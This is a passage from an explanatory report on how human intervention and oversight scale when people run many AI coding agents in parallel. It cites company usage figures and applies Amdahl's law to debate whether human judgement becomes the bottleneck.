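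Later figures come from individual AI companies, whose staff are unusually experienced with agents. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Experienced users in general let Claude act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

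OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones still needed at least one intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That averages about three full-time agents per researcher, far fewer than the 64 that Sumner ran. But usage varied widely. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

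### Less coordination or a new bottleneck?

On an optimistic reading, lead agents handle the coordination and people only set the goal. Groth no longer carries messages between agents, and Cursor's planners ran for a week by themselves. A more sceptical reading is that people's work has moved to writing specifications and reviewing results.

Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, supports the sceptical reading with Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much parallel work can speed up a job:

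$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{n}}$$

Here $S$ is the speed-up, $n$ is the number of agents and $h$ is the share of the work that only the person can do. If that share is 20%, eight agents make the job 3.3 times as fast and 16 make it four times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than five times as fast. Osmani considers this share to be human judgement, so starting more agents only lengthens the queue of work waiting for it.

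The optimistic reading is consistent with the law, because a lead can reduce $h$, the person's share of the work. If the lead takes on half of what the person does, eight agents make the job 4.7 times as fast, which is faster than 16 agents without a lead. But $h$ can also grow, for instance if vague instructions produce more changes for the person to check and reject.

cutlefish, in *TBM 427*, objects to the whole idea of a bottleneck that moves. Product development involves learning and deciding as well as producing, and rarely has one obvious blockage. This is a fair warning against applying the formula to a whole company, where a person's decisions about one feature often depend on how customers used the last one. It is less of a problem for a single job with a fixed end, such as porting a program.

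The optimistic reading fits best when a full description of the result already exists and a machine can check most of the result, as in the Bun and SQLite projects. People still made important decisions in both projects, but they could make most of them once and apply them to thousands of pieces of work.

New products and open-ended research fit the sceptical reading better. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that success in research is often hard to verify, and researchers have to backtrack and try new approaches. A lead agent can send more workers to explore, but a person may have to judge whether each result is worth pursuing. Success is also hard to verify in much ordinary office work. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses agents to prepare requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. The team may learn of a mistake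 only when an approval is delayed or money is lost, so adding worker agents would mainly give its staff more requests to check.
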